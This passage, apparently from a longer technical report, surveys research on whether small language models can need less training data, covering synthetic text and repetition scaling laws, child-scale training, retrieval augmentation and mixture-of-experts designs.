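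*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compared phi-3-medium with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic text alone, with each source repeated more than 20 times. The synthetic-only model scored 12 points higher on HumanEval and 5 points higher on competition mathematics, but 15 points lower on TriviaQA. When half of the synthetic text consisted of rewritten web pages, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 8 points. The final phi-4 mixture therefore included ordinary web pages, but the model was still weak at recalling facts. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA's science questions by 56.1% to 50.6%, but on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 3.0% correctly against GPT-4o's 39.4%.

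Phi-4's reasoning scores do not seem to come from test questions leaking into its training data. The team tested it on the American school mathematics contests of November 2024, which took place after they had collected all the training data. It scored higher than several much larger models, including GPT-4o.

Phi-4 also shows a moderate reduction in training tokens. It matched or beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on many reasoning tests after processing 10 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the Llama 3 models. The reduction is much smaller than phi-1's hundredfold one, and it did not extend to factual knowledge.

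### What is a repeated token worth?

A developer who has run out of good text can train on the same text again, but each pass teaches the model less. The model can already predict part of the text, and further training increasingly leads it to memorize the exact wording, which is called overfitting and does not help with other text.

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on an equal amount of fresh text, but that the gains fell off rapidly after that, according to *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026).

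Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, turned this rule of thumb into a scaling law. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, then added up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased ones. Their formula extends the one from Hoffmann's team:

L = 1.35 + 205 / N^0.283 + 16,597 / (D + η × D′)^0.435

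N is again the number of parameters, but D now counts only distinct tokens, and D′ counts the additional tokens that come from repeating or paraphrasing them. The factor η (eta) is the value of an additional token relative to a fresh one, where 1 means equally useful and 0 means useless. It falls as the additional tokens pile up:

η = (R / r) × (1 − e^(−r/R))

The ratio r is D′ divided by D, so with repetition it is the number of extra passes. R is a ceiling. If R is 4, even endless repetition is worth no more than four additional collections of the same size. For repetition, the fitted value is

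R ≈ 56,000 × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

so the ceiling drops when the model is larger, and also when it has more text per parameter.

For a model with 600 million parameters, the largest in the experiments, Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 12 billion tokens of text, and R is about 4.0. The table shows the average value of a token in each pass.

| Pass | Value relative to a fresh token |
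|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.88 |
| 3rd | 0.69 |
| 4th | 0.54 |
| 5th | 0.42 |
| 11th | 0.09 |

Four passes process 48 billion tokens and lower the loss about as much as 37 billion fresh tokens would. In this example, the formula predicts a loss of 2.71 after one pass and 2.44 after four. The loss would approach 2.36 with endless repetition and 2.02 with endless fresh text.

These limits mark three regimes. While the loss is between 2.71 and 2.36, training is *compute-bound*, because using more compute for extra passes can still lower the loss. At 2.36 it becomes *data-bound*, because only new text can lower the loss further. At 2.02 it becomes *model-bound*, because only more parameters can.

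The compute-bound stretch shrinks as models grow. The next table gives the ceiling R for several model sizes at 20 tokens per parameter, calculated from the published constants. The last two rows are for models larger than any that Qin's team trained.

| Parameters | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 |
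| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that four passes are a good choice only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models, or models with more text, should use fewer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which has 850 tokens per parameter, the formula implies that repeating all of its text forever would help at most as much as adding about 30% more text. This estimate applies the formula well outside the range it was tested on, and the exponents are uncertain even within that range. However, when the team fitted the formula to only their two smallest model sizes, it predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger reasonably well.

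### Paraphrasing the same text

The ceiling for paraphrases falls much faster as model size increases, but this may be partly because Qin's team used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write them. A larger model may have little to learn from a smaller one's paraphrases.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites. It predicted ordinary web text as well as a model trained on 1.48 times as many real tokens. This figure rose to 1.64 when the researchers joined all the rewrites of a document into one long text, and to 1.80 when they instead had the Llama model write out the reasoning that connects each part of a document to the next and inserted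 it between the parts.

These savings require a lot of generated text. Thirty-two rewrites of every document come to about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens, which at 1.48 times the data efficiency replace fewer than 100 million additional real ones. The Llama model had also trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the benefit may come from that earlier training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect the gains to hold without outside knowledge, given enough compute.

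Abdin's team at Microsoft compared 12 passes over synthetic text with four passes plus fresh web pages, for the same total number of tokens, and the 12-pass models scored higher on MMLU. The final phi-4 run repeated its synthetic text even more, for 13.8 passes, far beyond the point where Qin's formula gives a repeated token much value. These results can still be consistent with Qin's law, because the law predicts loss on ordinary web text rather than exam scores. Synthetic exercises resemble MMLU's questions much more closely than web pages do, so repeating an exercise can improve exam scores more than adding a new web page, even if it improves prediction of web text less.

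### BabyLM: as many words as a child hears

A person hears roughly 10 million to 100 million words by the end of early childhood. Large models train on one trillion to ten trillion, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026). The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to close some of that gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. Everyone trains on the same collection, so the competition compares methods. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) lists first-round entries that reordered sentences by difficulty and others that changed how the model fills in missing words.

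The main tests concern grammar. BLiMP, for example, uses pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and checks whether the model gives that one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Models that Stern's team trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens of web text scored 72%.

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) compares models trained on the 2026 BabyLM collection, which mixes speech to children, dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles, with models trained on the same number of words from the 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica. The main models had 58 million parameters and learned partly from larger models trained on the same text. With 10 million words, the BabyLM models scored about 8 points higher on the grammar test BLiMP, while the Britannica models scored about 20 points higher on a test of tracking objects as they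 move between boxes. With 37 million words, the Britannica models' lead on object tracking shrank to about 5 points. Vaira and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, with different random starting parameters, and the object-tracking scores varied considerably between runs.

Feng and Frank found a similar effect with even less text. They trained 16 models, each on 100,000 words from a single child's home, and tested them on new recordings. Every model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes. A simple program that counts five-word sequences reproduced most of the pattern, so much of the advantage came from local vocabulary. So when the task is narrow and the training set is small, it matters a great deal how closely the text resembles the task.

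None of these models is a usable assistant. The smallest BabyLM track allows about a five-hundredth of the training text phi-1 used. The tests measure whether a model has learned grammar and basic meaning, which is far less than it would need to sort customer messages or choose a software tool.

### Slowrun: unlimited compute

Entrants in the Slowrun benchmark also train on a fixed set of text, 100 million tokens of web pages, but can use unlimited compute. The entry with the lowest loss on unseen web pages wins.

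More compute helps only if the model does not memorize the text. *Weight decay*, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, helps prevent this. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 257-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens reached a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with a much stronger setting. Muennighoff's team had used the usual setting, so the four-pass rule may understate how far repetition can go. Xu and colleagues also had models predict the next word with some of the preceding words hidden. This reduced overfitting further and had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much distinct text, for models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

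*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong Slowrun baseline that averages the predictions of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each. Each model was trained for 32 passes, starting from different random parameters. Separate models tend to make different mistakes, so the average is more accurate than any one of them. The baseline reached a loss of 3.0476.

Slowrun expresses that as a saving in data by using reference models trained with nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. The reference loss is 3.1257 with 800 million tokens and 3.0462 with 1 billion. The baseline's loss is about 98% of the way from the first figure to the second, which corresponds to 996.5 million tokens. The baseline used 100 million, or about a tenth as much data.

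Mandal's team improved on this with a method called q0. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy trains partly to reproduce the previous copy's predictions, and a final step decides how much weight to give each copy in the average. With 256 total passes, the same as the baseline, q0 reached a loss of 3.0034, which corresponds to a twelvefold saving. With 960 passes, it reached 2.987, a 12.9-fold saving.

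The tenfold saving in text depends on how good the reference recipe is. With 100 million tokens, the best nanochat model has a loss of 4.73, so much of the saving reflects how poorly an ordinary recipe performs with so little text. The saving also takes much more compute, because the eight baseline models together process 25.6 billion tokens to match a reference model trained on about 1 billion.

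The size of the final system is a bigger problem for the question of small models. The baseline has to run all eight of its models, or 14.4 billion parameters, for every token. The best q0 result with 256 passes averages 128 copies, about 230 billion parameters, although 16 copies do almost as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the group but did not try it. Even a single Slowrun model has 18 parameters for every token of training text, nearly the reverse of Hoffmann's ratio. Slowrun saves text by using larger models, the opposite of what the forecasters hoped for.

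The resulting systems are also weak by current standards. The best q0 system correctly answered 49% of ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, most with four options. Phi-3-mini scored 95%, although its prompt included ten worked examples.

### Training first on artificial sequences

Some researchers have tried to reduce the amount of text a model needs by first training it on data that contains no language. In this approach, called *pre-pretraining*, the model learns to predict artificial sequences before it moves on to ordinary text. Some sequences consist of nested brackets, such as ([()][]), in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. Others come from a grid of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. Researchers hope that these sequences, which a computer can generate in any amount, teach a model to track structure over long distances.

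In one promising 2025 study, a 1-billion-parameter model trained first on bracket sequences needed 33% fewer tokens of English to reach a given loss, but the result came from a single training run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages, with three random seeds for each setup. It varied the model size, the kind of bracket sequence and the method of splitting text into tokens.

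The results often depended on the random seed. The smallest models were tested with 48 combinations of language, bracket sequence and method of splitting text, in three runs each. Pre-pretraining helped in every run for 20 combinations, hurt in every run for 6, and helped in some runs but hurt in others for the remaining 22. The gains were most reliable with one kind of bracket sequence and one way of splitting text.

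Stern's team found another reason for caution when they reproduced a published gain from the grid sequences. Pre-pretraining improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, by 5.4%. But when they changed only the scale of the model's random starting values, the model without pre-pretraining improved by 9.0%, and the difference between the two methods disappeared.

They then tested whether pre-pretraining was a good use of compute. When added to a fixed amount of ordinary text, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but with the best starting values the gain had disappeared by 1 billion. When the artificial sequences had to share a fixed compute budget with ordinary text, they never lowered the loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, using the compute for more passes over that text worked better. Models also began to lose their skill at the artificial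 sequences as soon as ordinary training started. Mixing the sequences in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve language prediction.

The largest model in these experiments had 881 million parameters. Stern and colleagues note that scores on some tests improved even where the loss did not, so pre-pretraining may still help with particular skills.

### Which of these gains reach models people use?

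Most of the measured savings come from models that are too small for everyday use. Qin's experiments stopped at 600 million parameters, Kim's model had 300 million, and the Slowrun models had 1.8 billion each. All are smaller than phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone.

Developers of larger models have adopted synthetic text and repetition, but they use them to extend a supply of trillions of tokens. In phi-4's training, synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the processed tokens but only about 18% of the distinct ones. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a released model that has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, mostly by rephrasing web pages.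 Rephrasing may have reduced the amount of human writing they needed, perhaps by nearly half, but the model still processed more tokens than Llama 3.

Needing less text matters most for languages and specialist fields where little text exists. There is less evidence for these cases, and Riazhskykh's results are discouraging. For the smallest models, pre-pretraining gave consistent gains in seven of eight setups in English, which has the most text of any language, but in only one of eight in Albanian.

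## Can a model look facts up instead of storing them?

Small models such as phi-4 can reason well but recall few facts. Forecasters hoped search would make up for this weakness. In *retrieval augmentation*, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input when it answers. If the documents supply the facts, the model may need fewer parameters, and perhaps less training text.

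### Why facts are hard for small models

A model that learns long division can apply it to any pair of numbers, but learning when one museum opened doesn't help it work out when another did. It has to store each date separately, and its parameters can hold only a limited amount of information.

Researchers measure a model's capacity to store facts in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so storing it takes about nine bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a study by Bojie Li of Pine AI, cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The low end comes from experiments with artificial facts, and a later estimate for GPT-style models was about 3.6. At those rates, storing one founding year takes two to five parameters, plus those needed to link the year to the right museum.

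Training on more text doesn't seem to raise the limit on how much a model can memorize. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* compared trained models with a stronger reference model and counted as memorized only the information about the training examples that the reference model could not account for. The most a model could memorize rose in proportion to its number of parameters, regardless of the dataset or the amount of training text. Chinchilla and LLaMA-13B made up for their smaller size with more text, but more text cannot make up for size indefinitely when a model has to store facts.

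At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model could hold 1 to 2 gigabytes of facts, even if it used every parameter to store them. A Meta team that built a retrieval system in 2022 needed 11 gigabytes for its copy of Wikipedia. Compressing the text would narrow this gap, because text is repetitive, but a model also needs many of its parameters for grammar and reasoning.

### Has factual recall improved at a fixed size?

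Small models released in 2026 reason much better than models of the same size from 2023. If facts cannot be compressed, the newer models should still recall about as many as the older ones. Li tested this with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The harder questions ask for details such as when a little-known museum was founded, or an obscure computer scientist's field and one of their papers.

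Six models of increasing size determined the tiers. A question went into the third tier, for instance, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier was for questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li excluded questions that a model could work out by a rule, such as arithmetic on dates, and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong, leaving 1,311.

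Li calibrated the test on 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation between models.

Li then fitted a formula relating scores to both size and release date, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the rise may be due to chance. If the Densing Law, under which density doubles every 3.5 months, held for facts, scores would rise by 1.29 points a month.

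Scores on established tests did rise over time. The table shows the monthly gain at a fixed model size, based on 25 to 30 models for each of the academic tests and only 10 for SimpleQA.

| Test | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 0.58 |
| Li's factual questions | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | 0.03 |

GPQA Diamond depends most on reasoning and improved fastest. SimpleQA, which tests only factual recall, hardly moved.

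A small gain is still possible, even though none was detected. The top of Li's interval is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, which is as much as a model gains from being 1.8 times larger. The Densing Law implies a yearly gain equivalent to making a model about 11 times larger, which the data rule out.

Li's study has several weaknesses. It scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, which penalizes models that were trained to decline when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%, so the newer model's lower score probably reflects its refusals more than a lack of knowledge. Five of the six models used to set the tiers are also in the calibration set, which could make the fit look better than it is. Li also produced the first version in about four days with AI agents and published it without any review.

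Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran that first version in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found that Li's code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted much of the criticism and changed the scoring, and the revised paper gives wide ranges for those sizes.

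The result on release dates held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC adjusted for differences between developers and between model families, removed the open models that determined the tiers, and scored the questions both ways. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every check. They also point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover factual recall, so it can still hold for other skills.

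Li's data also help define "small" for a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process any one token. Such a model has many parameters in total but far fewer *active parameters*, the ones it uses for a given token. Across 41 of these models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores and active parameters explained 41%. Arcee's Trinity Large should therefore recall facts more like a 400-billion-parameter model than like one with the 13 billion parameters it uses per token. It also needs as much computer memory as the larger model.

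### How retrieval works

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, used a typical retrieval system. They first cut web pages into passages of 900 tokens, with neighbouring passages overlapping by about a quarter so that a sentence cut off in one would probably appear whole in the next.

An *embedding model* then turned each passage into a vector, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. Developers train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The system compressed each vector to 128 bytes and stored it in an index.

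The same embedding model turns each question into a vector. The search program multiplies this vector by a passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more closely the passage should match the question. If vectors had only two numbers and the question's vector were (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. To save time, the index groups similar vectors into clusters, and the program searches only the 64 clusters nearest to the question.

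Finally, the system puts the five best passages in front of the question and passes everything to the language model, which continues the text as usual. The model can answer correctly without having stored the fact if the search finds the right passage and the model uses it.

Searching text takes fewer resources than storing it in parameters, but it still requires disk space and computation. For 20 billion tokens of text, Singh's index took up about 4 gigabytes and the text itself up to 80, which an ordinary disk can hold. Computing the vectors took about half as much arithmetic as pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Each question also requires a search and thousands of extra tokens for the model to read. Over a million questions, this adds about 2% of the computation used to pretrain the same model.

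A developer can add retrieval to a finished model in this way, without training it further. The developer can also give a model access to retrieved text throughout pretraining, so that it learns to use the passages. Two systems from 2021 and 2022 took the second approach, and their results were much of the early evidence for the forecast.

### RETRO: 7.5 billion parameters and a database

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind model that handles text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a search program finds similar chunks in a database and returns them with the 64 tokens that followed each one. The model uses these passages to predict the next chunk. If a text begins like a report on a tennis final, the retrieved passages might contain the winner's name. During training, the program skipped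 passages from the document the model was reading, because they could have contained the next words.

The largest RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters, 8% more than a version without retrieval. It predicted text better than the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on most parts of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. The team left GPT-3 out of the comparison because Jurassic-1 and Gopher had already beaten it on almost every part. Retrieval did not help on mathematics problems or chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, probably because similar passages rarely contained anything useful.

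RETRO's database may have contained some of the test text. The team removed documents that closely resembled the tests, but some overlap remained. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the perplexity of a smaller model was 23.0 without retrieval, 19.0 with a database of Wikipedia text, and 3.9 with the full database. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of the last improvement to near-copies of the test articles. However, retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with any retrieved text, and on 23 Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the team collected its data.

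RETRO used fewer parameters and less training compute than GPT-3, but more text. The team trained it on 419 billion tokens, about 40% more than GPT-3, and gave it a database of 1.75 trillion tokens for the tests. Together these come to more than seven times GPT-3's training text. By the 6 × N × D rule, RETRO's training compute was about a seventeenth of GPT-3's.

Retrieval can be added after pretraining. The team froze the parameters of finished models and trained only the added retrieval parts, using 3% as many sequences as in pretraining. These models performed nearly as well as those that had used retrieval throughout pretraining.

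### Atlas: 64 examples against PaLM

Answering factual questions is close to a narrow task, unlike predicting text. Natural Questions is a set of questions people typed into Google, each with a short answer that a program can check. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested a retrieval system from Meta on it.

Atlas combines a search model with T5, Google's pretrained language model. The Meta team trained the two together for another 10,000 steps, in which T5 filled in missing words using 20 retrieved passages. The search model learned to favour passages that helped T5 predict the correct words, so nobody had to label passages as relevant. The team then fine-tuned the system on 64 question-and-answer pairs.

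| Model | Parameters | Correct on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 28.2% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 29.9% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 35.5% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 39.6% |
| Atlas | 11 billion | 42.4% |

Atlas beat PaLM by almost three points with about a fiftieth of the parameters. Nearly all of its success came from the passages it retrieved. A 3-billion-parameter version correctly answered 45.0% of the questions in a variant of the test, while the same kind of model without retrieval correctly answered 6.5%.

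PaLM and the other large models were prompted baselines, with up to 64 examples and no access to documents. Other researchers had given Gopher 15 examples and passages from Google Search, and it reached 38.4%. Atlas scored 38.7% with the same 15 examples and the same number of passages. Search therefore only brought the large model level with the small one, even though the best version of the Gopher system ran the model 450 times for each question. Gopher was only prompted, so it is unclear how well it would have done with fine-tuning.

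Retrieval helped less on MMLU, whose exam questions often require reasoning as well as facts. With five examples per subject, Atlas scored 47.9%, ahead of GPT-3's 43.9% but far behind Chinchilla's 67.5%. Larger models still did better with retrieval. After further training on other multiple-choice questions, Atlas scored 56.3% with 770 million parameters and 65.8% with 11 billion.

Like RETRO, Atlas did not reduce the amount of training text. It started from T5, which had already completed its ordinary pretraining, and the Meta team then used the same 387 million passages, roughly 40 billion tokens, for both the extra training and the database.

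The database does reduce the need for new training text when facts change. The team wrote questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for. They fine-tuned Atlas on the 2017 answers, then replaced its 2017 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2020. Without any further training, Atlas gave the 2020 answer to 53.1% of the questions, compared with 2.9% for a T5 model of the same size without retrieval. For a narrow task that depends on changing information, such as prices or product details, a developer can update the documents instead of collecting more training data.

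### Should a token go into training or into the database?

RETRO and Atlas differ from the models they beat in many ways, so they give only a rough idea of how much training text a database can replace. Singh and colleagues studied this more directly by training their own models from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The models used the design of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and came in six sizes from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model then answered questions from nine tests, with databases of up to 20 billion tokens.

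The team measured the loss on the correct answer. Its formula takes the one from Hoffmann's team and subtracts a new term for retrieval:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + L₀ − C × N^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × S)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and pretraining tokens, and S is the number of tokens in the database, all in billions. Singh's team fitted the other constants separately for each test. A positive δ (delta) means smaller models gain more from retrieval, and a positive ζ (zeta) means models with less training text per parameter gain more. Because of the logarithm, each addition to the database helps less than the one before.

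On Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26, so a model one-tenth the size gains about four times as much from the same database if it has the same amount of training text per parameter. Ten times the training text cuts the gain by about 45%. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine tests. The formula predicted the loss for held-out combinations of size and training text with an average error of about 6%, but it was less accurate when predicting the 30-million-parameter model's results from those of the larger models.

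Most of the benefit came from a small database. With one database token per parameter, the models got a median of 91% of the largest gain measured. For a 1-billion-parameter model, that is a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of text. RETRO kept improving as its database grew from 4 billion tokens to 1.7 trillion, which seems to conflict with this result. Some of that improvement came from near-copies of the tests, but RETRO's database also grew to more than 200 tokens per parameter, while Singh's never exceeded 20. A much larger database may contain rare facts that a small random sample of the web does not.

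Singh's team also estimated how many pretraining tokens one database token could replace. On Natural Questions, the estimate was 0.23 for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 for those trained on ten, and 13.6 for those trained on a hundred. Across all the tests, a database token became worth more than a training token at around five training tokens per parameter. Developers now train small models on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, so extra text would seem to help more in a database than in pretraining. The improvement may still be small, because a database token can replace so many pretraining tokens partly because a heavily trained model gains little from more pretraining.

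Retrieval also helps when the database contains only text from the model's own training data. For the models with at least 728 million parameters, such a database gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of a database of unseen text. Retrieval mostly supplied material that the models had already been trained on but had not fully retained. Using the same text for training and retrieval doesn't reduce the amount of text a developer needs.

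### Better probabilities, but not more right answers

The loss results favour the forecast, because small models gained the most from retrieval. But when Singh and colleagues counted correct answers instead, retrieval improved accuracy more for larger models and for those with more training text. This was true on all six multiple-choice tests for which they could fit the formula to error rates.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. The table gives the probability that each of two models assigns to the right answer and to the most likely wrong answer.

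| | Right answer | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no retrieval | 2% | 5% |
| Small model, with retrieval | 8% | 12% |
| Larger model, no retrieval | 20% | 22% |
| Larger model, with retrieval | 26% | 21% |

Retrieval quadruples the probability that the small model gives to the right answer, which greatly reduces its loss. But the retrieved passages also make the wrong answer more likely, so the small model still chooses the wrong one. Retrieval raises the larger model's probability for the right answer by less than a third, but that is enough for it to switch to the right answer.

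People who compare models on narrow tasks usually count right answers. By that measure, giving every model the same retrieval system widened the gap between small and large models on these tests. But several of the tests depend on common sense or reasoning, so they don't show whether retrieval closes the gap when the task is to look up a fact.

On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which do ask for specific facts, the share of wrong answers barely varied across the experiment, so the team could not fit the formula to it. But Atlas went from 6.5% to 45.0% with retrieval. The difference probably comes from how the two teams built their systems. Atlas searched all of Wikipedia, and the Meta team had trained it to use the passages and then fine-tuned it on the task. Singh's models had no such training and searched a random sample of web text, which is unlikely to contain the answers to most trivia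 questions.

The wording of the search also matters. When Singh's team rewrote the search queries to resemble the correct answers, results improved on the tests that depend on knowledge but changed little on the others. A real system doesn't know the answer before it searches, so this shows roughly how much a model could gain from better searches. A small model that searches well could make up for much of what it hasn't memorized, but would gain little on tasks where the difficulty is reasoning.

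## Do mixture-of-experts and other parameter-efficient designs need less data?

Retrieval lets a model store fewer facts in its parameters, while other designs try to get more out of the parameters themselves. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, low-rank adaptation trains only a small add-on, and recursive networks run the same few parameters many times. Of these designs, only recursive networks do without large amounts of text, and they solve puzzles that contain no language.

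### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has an *attention* step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, every token passes through every parameter. (This sense of "dense" is unrelated to capability density in the Densing Law.) A mixture of experts replaces most of the feed-forward networks with groups of smaller ones, called *experts*, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, so any specialisation develops during training.

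The Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best-known mixture-of-experts models in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, the last 58 of which contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 others, from which a router picks eight for each token.

The network represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and the router has a list of the same length for each expert. To score an expert, the router multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds the products, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. It keeps the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum, which gives eight weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds the token's original numbers, the shared expert's output, and the weighted outputs of the eight chosen experts. Training adjusts the router's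 lists along with all the other parameters.

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, so the others get little training. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a *bias*, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignores when weighting their outputs. After each training step, DeepSeek lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underused one by the same amount.

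Suppose a router has to pick two of three experts, and their scores for a token are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.39. It picks the first two and weights them 60% and 40%. If the second expert is overloaded and the other two experts' biases stay at zero, the second's adjusted score falls to 0.389 after 11 steps, and the router picks the first and third experts instead.

### What DeepSeek-V3 saved

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Only the active ones add to the computation, so the 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table compares the base model with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which is dense, on the same tests, all run by DeepSeek.

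| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 36 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | 52.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval | 65.2% | 54.9% |
| Natural Questions | 40.0% | 41.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the tests with about an eleventh of the computation, but it was trained on almost exactly as much text. It also saved no memory, because a computer has to hold all 671 billion parameters when any of them may be needed for the next token. Epoch AI's limit for a gaming card was 28 billion to 40 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that a model's total parameter count is a better predictor of how many facts it recalls than its active parameter count.

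The mixture-of-experts design doesn't account for all of the scores. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, which gets more training out of the same text. In a trial with a smaller mixture-of-experts model of 229 billion parameters, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% with no extra tokens, although the MMLU score fell by about a point and the model's prediction of ordinary text hardly changed.

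DeepSeek used the computation it saved to train its later models on more text. The token counts for the first two models below come from a survey, *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024), and the figures for the last two come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The compute column again uses the 6 × N × D rule with active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute |
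|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (January 2024) | 67 billion | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

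DeepSeek-V2, the company's first mixture-of-experts model on this list, took about a quarter more computation to train than the dense 67-billion-parameter model and processed four times as much text. V4-Flash took less computation than V3 and processed more than twice as much text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4-Flash's successor was trained on 45 trillion tokens, some of them from images, and that its base model is about as good as V4-Pro with far fewer active parameters. The smaller model caught up with the larger one, as forecasters had hoped, but it used about a third more training data than V4-Pro.

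### What the scaling laws say about data

DeepSeek may simply have had text to spare. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much text the design itself calls for.

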